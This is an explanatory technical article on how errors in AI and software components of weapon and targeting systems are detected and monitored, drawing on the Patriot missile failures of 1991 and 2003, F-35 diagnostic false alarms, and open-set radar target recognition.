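# Error detection and self-monitoring in AI components of weapon and targeting systems

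## How an AI component can check itself before anyone acts

In weapon and targeting systems, error detection and self-monitoring are techniques for finding an AI component's wrong outputs before a person or a weapon acts on them. An AI component is software that engineers build with machine learning, by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules. It may label an object in a drone picture, rank possible targets or draft an intelligence report. Some components are inside weapons, while others are part of decision-support systems, which give recommendations to people and do not release weapons themselves. A monitor is hardware or software that checks the component while it runs, by examining its inputs, internal state or outputs.

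Military electronics ran self-checks long before they used machine learning. One such check is the built-in test, a routine that looks for known faults in the equipment's own hardware and software. Self-checking is harder with machine learning, because a trained model can run without any of these faults and still mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher.

### From the sensor to the decision

United States doctrine divides dynamic targeting, the handling of targets that turn up at short notice, into six steps. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military knowledge, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A check on an AI component has to come before "engage" to be of much use.

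Klare (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon, in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, lists targets, ranks them by importance and proposes units and munitions for each strike. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before the order goes out.

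In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs a fuel truck beside a road. A built-in test can find dead pixels in the camera. Separate software can check whether the drone's height, its viewing angle and the weather are within the component's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is approved to work.

A detection model draws a box around a truck in a video. Real vehicles do not vanish for one frame and come back in the next, so a monitor can flag boxes that flicker. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that does this.

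Next, a second model labels the object "missile launcher" with 90% confidence. A check at this point can compare the picture with the model's training pictures or examine the model's internal values. The component can also return "unknown" and refer the case to a person, which engineers call abstention, or it can give a coarser label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) contains a worked example of camp protection in which the system classifies objects in aerial images only coarsely, analyses their tracks, and shows an officer its confidence and the features that contributed most to the result.

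Fusion combines the label with existing records about the place, such as maps, older reports or intercepted radio traffic. A check at this stage can look for entries that contradict each other or that nobody has updated in years.

The ranking software then moves the truck up the list, since a launcher matters more than a fuel truck, and it may also propose a weapon. Hard limits help at this stage. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official's example of the mismatches that AI produced in one Air Force test, a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A simple rule about sensors and weather could have caught this error. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that the errors in these plans were subtle, less obvious than putting tanks on an air mission, and that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

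The last check is a person. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval of every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons, and a justification that the officer can trace to the data sources. The officer in the camp-protection example can also postpone the decision and collect more information.

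A wrong label probably gets harder to spot at later stages. At classification, a truck's label appears beside its picture, but by the ranking stage it is one row in a list, and the reviewer may never open the picture. However, only the later stages have the map and the other reports, so a check on the picture cannot replace a check after fusion. The number of people also matters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Some of the other 1,980 presumably caught errors, though nobody had put them there for that purpose.

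### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause, typically a defect. An error is the wrong internal state or output that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the service that the whole system delivers departs from its intended function. A monitor is meant to catch errors before they lead to a failure.

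In the fuel truck example, suppose that nearly all the training pictures showed launchers at a slant. That gap in the data is the fault, and it stays dormant while the drone views objects from the side. When the drone passes straight overhead, the classifier labels the truck a "missile launcher", which is the error. The error may never hurt anyone, since a second picture from the side could correct the label a minute later. If the truck instead reaches the officer's list as a launcher, the system has failed. A monitor can act after the classifier produces the label and before the truck reaches the list. Developers are responsible for removing the fault itself, with better data or more testing.

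Whether a wrong label counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the team that built the classifier, it is a failure because it has left their component, while for the fusion software downstream it is a fault from outside. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component is a fault for the next, and this chain can run through as many components as the system has.

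An error stays latent until a signal reveals it. In targeting, a silent failure is a wrong output that triggers no alarm. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure and use "silent" for a system that delivers no output at all, which an operator would notice.

A system can meet its specification and still fail because the people who wrote the specification described the function badly. "Wrong" and "out of specification" therefore overlap only in part. An out-of-specification output breaks a stated requirement or comes from conditions for which the component is not approved. It is usually easier to detect than a wrong output because there is a document to check it against.

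A US Air Force test produced a failure similar to the fuel-truck case. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from December 2021, describes an experimental target recogniser that did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a well-calibrated component that reports 90% is right nine times in ten. An operator who relied on this recogniser's confidence figure would have been worse off than one who never saw it. Simpson gave the figures orally and they are approximate, but the gap is too large to be explained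 by rounding.

### Four sources of error

Errors can enter a recommendation in four ways, and a check that suits one of them may miss the rest.

Broken equipment is the most familiar cause of bad input. A camera with dead or shifted pixels or a noisy signal gives the model a damaged picture. Engineers know what such damage looks like and can test for it. Ferreira and colleagues list a backup sensor among the remedies.

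Equipment that works can still deliver an input from outside the approved conditions. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven's accuracy at identifying objects is roughly 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Whether fog counts as outside the approved conditions depends on what the developers wrote down, and the same is true of the viewing angle for the Air Force recogniser. If its ODD included a range of viewing angles, the near-vertical view fell outside that range and a simple rule could have caught it. If the ODD didn't mention angles, the picture was formally within the approved conditions but unlike the training data, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

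A model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary input. Ferreira and colleagues note that the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was right on close to 91% of the test pictures at the time of their survey, and researchers assume that those pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. The pictures it got wrong need not look unusual. Sometimes a model errs because it has learned a shortcut from the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system could mislabel an ordinary picture of a dog in the snow.

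An AI system can make an error even when every component works correctly, if its reference data is wrong. For example, the classifier may find a building and the fusion software may look it up, but the stored record is out of date. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that US intelligence maps did not show that the school, once part of a military base, had been converted to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played a role, but the weakness in the data exists either way.

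### Monitors and their responses

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks measured conditions, such as position or weather, against the approved ones before the model runs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor also runs before the model and compares the input with the training data. A model-behaviour monitor, which the paper calls "out-of-model-scope", checks the model's internal values or its output for signs of a wrong answer. None of these monitors checks whether the map on file is correct.

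After an alarm, the system can warn the operator and continue, abstain, switch to a simpler or safer fallback behaviour, or terminate the action. Intermediate responses are also possible. Ferreira and colleagues suggest replacing a doubtful choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". The National Academies recommend that a self-driving car slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object ahead, which gives it a better view at little risk.

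No fallback response is safe in every situation. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. In a military system, abstaining on a parked truck causes a delay of a few minutes, but abstaining on an incoming missile could lead to the loss of the ship.

### What an alarm is worth

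A monitor's missed-error rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags as wrong. How far to trust an alarm depends on both rates and on how often the component is wrong.

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a monitor that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones will flag 40 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones. About 30% of its 135 alarms are therefore justified. The other 865 recommendations pass, and 10 of them are wrong.

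So seven alarms in ten are false, although the false-alarm rate is only 10%. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and a tenth of the large group is more than four fifths of the small one. If $p$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that the monitor catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are justified} = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

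With the same monitor and a different share of wrong recommendations, the numbers change a great deal.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Alarms | Justified alarms | Errors among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |
| 50 | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 200 | 240 | 160 (67%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| 400 | 380 | 320 (84%) | 80 of 620 (12.9%) |
| 750 | 625 | 600 (96%) | 150 of 375 (40%) |

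In the bottom two rows, the error share of 400 in 1,000 matches Maven's 60% accuracy, and 750 in 1,000 matches the Air Force recogniser's results on near-vertical pictures. These rows are only an illustration, because accuracy at naming objects is not the same as accuracy of finished recommendations. When the component is good, an alarm is usually false and a pass is nearly always right. When it is bad, almost all alarms are justified, but passes are much less reliable. In the last row, two in five of the recommendations that passed without an alarm are wrong. Most of this monitor's alarms are false when fewer than one recommendation in nine is wrong.

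The table also keeps the monitor's rates at 80% and 10% as the component gets worse. This is optimistic, because fog that confuses a classifier may well confuse its monitor too. The National Academies likewise note that ODD detectors that use machine learning to judge the weather or light make errors of their own.

Designers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by moving a threshold, but then the monitor misses more errors. How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on tempo. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a think-tank report that describes Maven's ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If each decision carried one recommendation, the monitor in the worked example would raise an alarm every 27 seconds, and some operators would presumably stop looking at the alarms.

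### Something to compare with

The arithmetic assumed that someone knows which 50 recommendations are wrong. Testers know because they chose what to put in front of the camera. In the field, people often learn what a target really was only at the "assess" step, after the strike, if at all. A monitor therefore has to compare the output with something else that is available before the strike.

A monitor can often check conventional software against a written rule, but few such rules exist for perception. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) observes that it is very hard to derive from first principles what a vision component's correct output would be, so engineers treat the labelled training data as the specification. The monitor can therefore check correctness only indirectly, for example by measuring how far a new input lies from the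 training examples.

A monitor that measures how far an input is from the training data can miss some new types of object. As the National Academies explain, a model learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new type of object differs from the known types only in other features, the model's internal representation of it will resemble those of the known types, and the monitor won't flag it. For example, the monitor could miss a fuel truck that has the same outline as a launcher and differs only in its fittings.

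A second sensor gives a more independent comparison. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that use another camera or a laser scanner to find objects that a model missed or misplaced, but they claim this only for tasks with a geometrical component. A laser scanner can confirm that something the size of a truck is beside the road, but it is little help in determining what the truck is used for.

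Several models can also vote. Cheng and colleagues describe the m-of-n rule, which accepts a result when m out of n sources agree. How much this helps depends on whether the sources make errors independently. Suppose two monitors like the one in the worked example were fully independent, and either could raise the alarm. Together they would miss only 2 of the 50 errors, but they would raise about 180 false alarms instead of 95. If both were trained on the same slanted pictures, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the second would add little except false alarms. Avižienis and colleagues call the result of such shared errors a common-mode failure.

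The component's own confidence is the easiest comparison to make, but it is close to worthless without calibration. Calibration needs labelled data, and the National Academies stress that these data should resemble as closely as possible the inputs the component will receive after deployment. In war, the opponent partly influences those inputs. The monitor's error rates have the same problem, since the 80% and 10% figures also come from test data, and engineers cannot confirm before deployment that the unfamiliar inputs in their test set resemble those that will appear in use.

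The remaining option is to check the label against stored intelligence, which is already available after fusion. This would catch the wrong label on the fuel truck if the file showed a fuel depot at that spot, but would confirm it if the file still listed a missile battery that had moved away a year earlier.

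## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Targeting software gave wrong outputs without an alarm long before it contained any machine learning. One example is Patriot, a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In the 1991 war it let a real missile through, and in the 2003 war it shot down friendly aircraft. In both wars, its computer used written rules to classify the objects its radar detected, comparing their speed, height and path with stored criteria. Patriot is still worth studying because official investigators worked out much of why it failed and published their findings, which rarely happens with targeting software.

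### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded, that no Patriots were launched at the Scud, and that Army investigators concluded a computer failure had paralysed the system. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the computer was running but had miscalculated where the Scud would be.

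When Patriot's radar first detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts the object's next position from its velocity and the time of the last detection. The radar then processes only a limited area around that position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system classifies it as a Scud. If the prediction is too far off, the Scud is outside the gate and the system discards it.

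The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers. To use the count in a prediction, the computer had to convert it into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

$$0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

Patriot's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, so the computer had to cut this expansion off somewhere. GAO does not print the stored value, but a cut after 23 binary places reproduces its figures (the remaining bit presumably held the sign). The stored value is then 838,860 divided by $2^{23}$, and it is too small by

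$$0.1 - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} = \frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 9.54 \times 10^{-8}$$

The converted time therefore fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second ($9.54 \times 10^{-8}$ seconds) with every tick. The clock ticked 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so the error grew to 0.343 seconds. GAO's table lists the same error and its effect on the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
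|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot loses a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times the tolerable amount. The shifts in GAO's table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere in the report, 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second), the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still too large for Patriot to track the missile. Rounding the stored value up instead of truncating it would have cut the error to a quarter and raised the limit from 20 hours to about 80.

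GAO doesn't explain why the accumulated error mattered. If the clock is a third of a second slow for two successive detections, the error should almost cancel out when the software subtracts one time from the other. The shifts only make sense if the software compared a slow time with a more accurate one, perhaps because it did not convert all times in the same way.

The Army had a warning two weeks before the strike. On 11 February, the office that maintained Patriot's software received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift of the gate after eight hours. Simple extrapolation gives a 50% shift after 20 hours, but according to GAO the officials did not use the data to work out a limit. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without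 saying how long that was. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its final run at about the time of this message. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

A very simple monitor would have detected this error. Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, against targets flying at up to twice the speed of sound. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. The battery was therefore outside what is now called its operational design domain in both running time and target speed. The clock already recorded the running time, so an alarm at eight hours would have needed only one comparison.

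Engineers could also have checked the converted time against the whole-number count, which stayed exact. The check would have needed an outside clock or more than 24 bits, because a monitor using the same shortened value of 0.1 would have reproduced the error and failed to detect it.

The radar data contained a third clue. Scuds should appear near the middle of the gate, so if successive tracks are further and further off-centre, something is wrong with the predictions. The Israelis captured this evidence with data recorders attached to their Patriots. Patriot had no internal recorder, and US commanders decided against external ones because they believed the recorders might shut the system down. The concern was reasonable, since any monitor added to a weapon can itself cause a failure, but because of the decision, the Americans learned of the drift only from Israeli recordings.

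### The aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The board explains that the pilot's side believed the battery was the enemy's.

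The British loss is the better documented of the two. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the air force's inquiry. The Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

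The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen. Its symbol was that of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

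Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile because of its flight profile and because it sent no identification signal. Engineers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

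The electronic challenge is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing reply was one of Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile, so the unanswered challenge did not independently confirm the label. A missing reply is also weak evidence in general, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

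The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power supply failure. Ground crew had successfully tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any challenge during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. The investigators learned that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. There was a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

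Mode 1, an unencrypted code used by all coalition aircraft in Iraq, could also have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain why it lacked the codes. The limited communications also left the crew with a poor picture of other air traffic. With a better picture, they would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder.

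Caplin (2004), the defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. That seems right, because the deaths required both the transponder failure and the broad criteria. The inquiry also blamed crew training, which taught people to react quickly and trust the system but spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

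Less is public about the loss of the American aircraft, in which Lieutenant Nathan White died (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board states that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, the American aircraft must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret, and the board concedes in its summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

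The board's harshest finding is that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" across the campaign. The same weakness had shown up in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so even with a very low error rate, the system could be expected to misidentify a few friendly aircraft as missiles. Designers had optimised Patriot for heavy missile attacks, where automatic operation makes sense, but in 2003 almost everything in the air was friendly.

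### Why built-in test did not help

A built-in test compares a measurement with a value that engineers know in advance. When equipment starts up, it typically reads back its memory, measures its supply voltages, feeds a known signal into the receiver and checks the output. It repeats some of these checks while it runs, and a technician can start the longer ones on the ground. Such tests are good at finding a dead amplifier or corrupted memory. But nobody knows in advance what the next object on the radar will be, so the equipment has no stored value to check its classification against.

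Patriot could probably have passed even a perfect built-in test on both occasions. In 1991, every register held the bits that the design specified. In 2003, the British inquiry reports no defect in the battery's radar or computer, and its Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout. The computer measured the Tornado's flight, compared it with the criteria and found a match. The fault was in the criteria, which a built-in test would not catch because it only checks that the system works as designed. It would likewise not check whether a trained classifier's weights produce correct classifications.

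Built-in test is supposed to detect a lost power supply, but the transponder's test did not cover that failure. The ground crew's satisfactory check was also of little help, because it showed only that the transponder was working at the time, and the investigators could not tell when it had stopped responding.

### False alarms on the F-35

The self-tests on a later aircraft, the F-35 fighter, raise too many alarms. Its prognostic health management system detects failures on board and produces a code for each. On the ground, maintainers load these codes into a logistics system called ALIS.

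The best-known figure is an 80% false-positive rate. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, Representative Michael Turner, then chairman of the House panel on tactical aircraft, says he and his colleagues learned of it on a visit to Eglin Air Force Base. He most likely meant that four in five alarms were false, since hardly any F-35 could fly if the system flagged 80% of all healthy parts. Even a decent monitor can easily produce that many false alarms when healthy parts far outnumber broken ones. The figure is second-hand, and it is unclear how anyone measured it.

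The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, documented the problem in its report for fiscal year 2015. False alarms created unplanned work for maintainers, and ALIS had no troubleshooting solution for about 45% of the codes. Two of its modules could also give conflicting results on whether the same aircraft was fit for a mission, and supervisors could override only one of the modules. The software used a "nuisance filter list", evidently to suppress codes not worth a maintainer's time. Such a filter reduces false alarms, but it also hides any real fault that produces a filtered code.

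In its report for fiscal year 2017, DOT&E still called the health management system immature. It led maintainers to remove parts that had not failed. These parts added to the backlog of an overloaded repair system, passed a test at the manufacturer and returned to the supply chain labeled "Re-Test OK". On average, 21% of the aircraft were waiting for parts, against a goal of no more than 12%. DOT&E lists the needless removals as one of several causes. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* mentions that a software patch helped to filter the false alarms, but gives no rate before or after the patch.

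*F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of DOT&E's March 2026 annual report, describes the current position. It gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether Turner's 80% has improved. DOT&E's complaint is now about errors that go unrecorded. The aircraft's mission systems can become unstable, and the pilot may then have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them, so the reliability statistics omit much of the instability. DOT&E recommends that the health management system detect and record the resets, as it did in each of its three previous annual reports. Patriot had no internal recorder in 1991, and the F-35 still depends on pilots' memory for a record of some of its failures.

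### Repairs, and what a monitor could detect today

The Army's corrected software compensated for the clock error, and GAO checked the correction by repeating the key calculations. The Army also ran an endurance test to look for other faults that might appear after long runs.

After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command added three recommendations to those of the inquiry. Every aircraft should exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, engineers should modify the transponder installation so that every type of failure triggers the cockpit warning, and commanders should review operational doctrine to improve liaison between forces and the coordination of airspace. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that implementation was under way. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for a repair of Mode 4, safe corridors for returning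 aircraft, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The public summary does not show how many of these recommendations the Army carried out. DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal year 2005 that a proper evaluation of a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft.

Several of the faults from 2003 would have been easy to detect even with the methods available then. A voltage sensor can detect that a transponder has lost power. The check after take-off covers even failures that nobody has anticipated, because it tests whether the transponder's reply is received. A start-up check at the battery could have detected that the Mode 1 codes were missing, and the display could have shown the crew that one of their two means of identification was unavailable.

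The wrong label is much harder to catch. An out-of-distribution monitor would probably not have flagged the Tornado, since strike aircraft descending towards their base are very common in that airspace. A monitor that kept checking the label against the flight path might have done better, because the path would soon have stopped matching a missile's. A comparison with the flight plans and tracks held at headquarters might also have done better, if the battery had had its communications equipment. Engineers could also stop treating a missing transponder reply as evidence of an enemy and let the system return "unknown" instead.

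All of this takes time or information that the crew did not have. They had about a minute, and if the symbol had been right and they had followed a monitor's warning to wait for a clearer track, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives. Still, the case for waiting was strong in March 2003, when nearly everything in the air belonged to the coalition. It would be weaker under the heavy missile attack for which Patriot's designers had prepared. A threshold that suits one war may therefore be wrong for the next, and someone has to notice when conditions change. The inquiry's criticism of the missile criteria was essentially that nobody had adjusted them for Iraq.

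## Radar target recognition that can answer "unknown"

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so they could have narrowed them for Iraq, but a classifier that learns from examples has no written criteria to narrow. It has a fixed list of vehicle types and assigns one of them to every vehicle image it receives, even when the vehicle isn't on the list. Researchers are trying to build classifiers that can answer "unknown" instead, and much of the public work on military vehicles uses radar images.

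Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. It works at night and through cloud, but the pictures look little like photographs. Metal corners appear as bright points, vehicles cast radar shadows, and interference between echoes covers everything in a grain called speckle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic way to search such a picture, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. The first stage discards regions that obviously contain no target, the second separates real targets from natural clutter, and a classifier then names the vehicle.

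The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each type on its list. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \ldots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \cdots + e^{f_K}}$$

These probabilities add up to 100% for every picture. If the list has seven types and the picture shows an eighth, the seven still share the full 100%, and the type with the largest share becomes the label. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) explains that training only teaches the classifier to tell the listed types apart, so it can assign an unlisted vehicle to one of them with high confidence.

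### The MSTAR images

Most published experiments use MSTAR, a set of radar pictures that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. A Sandia National Laboratories sensor recorded ten types of vehicle from all sides, according to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). The vehicles include the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, engineers train a network on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17° (the depression angle) and test it on pictures taken at 15°. Modern networks identify about 99% of the test pictures correctly.

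That figure overstates how well they recognise vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a newer dataset, points out that MSTAR's collection conditions were ideal and that some of its target samples were never released. A more serious problem is that networks can identify the vehicles from the ground around them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) set the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 picture to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of terrain. A network trained and tested on these frames was still right 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Researchers have known about this shortcut since 2004, and the new experiment shows that it still works in modern networks. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, was right 79.2% of the time without the vehicle.

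The newer dataset has the same flaw. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and Shaya's network identified the vehicle in 63.3% of test pictures from the background alone when the training pictures came from the same scenes. When the test pictures came from new scenes, accuracy on whole pictures fell to 22.8%. Hiding the background raised it to 30.8%, so the terrain had been causing some of the errors.

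### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar picture

A system needs a score for how familiar each picture is in order to answer "unknown". Three common scores use numbers that the trained classifier already produces, and a fourth method changes the training.

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. If no type gets a high probability, the picture is probably unfamiliar. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this score as slightly worse than other techniques but an ideal baseline.

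The energy score uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log\left(e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \cdots + e^{f_K}\right)$$

Suppose a classifier with three types gives one picture the logits 8, 5 and 4, and another the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is 94% for both. But the energy scores are 8.07 and 4.07, because the classifier found much weaker evidence for every type in the second picture.

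The Mahalanobis distance looks further inside the network. Before computing the logits, the network summarises each picture as a list of numbers, its feature vector $f(x)$. Engineers calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each vehicle type in the training data, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the features vary within a type. The score is then

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

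The score is the distance to the nearest type, with a minus sign so that higher still means more familiar. The matrix adjusts for each feature's normal variation within a type. A deviation of 3 adds 4.5 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.28 if it is 4.

The remaining method, outlier exposure, gives the classifier examples of things that are not on its list. For labelled vehicles, training rewards a confident and correct answer as usual. For the outliers, it rewards an even spread of probability over all types. The quantity that training minimises is

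$$L = \text{loss on labelled vehicles} + \lambda \times \text{loss on outliers against an even spread}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. With seven types, the ideal response to an outlier is a probability of one seventh, about 14%, for each. Engineers could also add an eighth type called "other" and train it on the outliers. Either way, the classifier learns from the outliers that someone happened to collect.

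These methods have no stable ranking. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compared three scores on a classifier for small photographs, using six sets of unfamiliar images and thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Depending on the set, the softmax score wrongly accepted between 31% and 59% of the unfamiliar images, the energy score between 8% and 53%, and the Mahalanobis score between 13% and 69%. The Mahalanobis score was the best on two sets and the worst on two others, so a developer who tested it on only one set could have reached very different conclusions depending on which set they chose.

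### Setting the threshold

The system reports the label if the score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise answers "unknown".

Suppose a detector gives five pictures of listed vehicles the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.58. Four pictures of unlisted vehicles get 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.90 accepts four of the five listed vehicles and one of the four unlisted ones. To accept the fifth listed vehicle, an engineer would have to lower the threshold to 0.58, and the detector would then misidentify two unlisted vehicles as listed ones.

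AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen listed vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen unlisted one. The example has 20 such pairs, and the listed vehicle scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, the detector tends to score unlisted vehicles higher than listed ones.

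Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of unlisted vehicles that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the listed ones. "Positive" here means that the system accepted the picture as familiar, so for a monitor this is the rate of missed errors. The false alarms are the 5% of listed vehicles that the system rejects.

Developers can directly control only the share of listed vehicles that pass the threshold. They can set aside some pictures of listed vehicles and choose the threshold that 95% of them exceed. But measuring how many unlisted vehicles will also pass requires pictures of unlisted vehicles, and the vehicles that matter most may be ones nobody has photographed yet.

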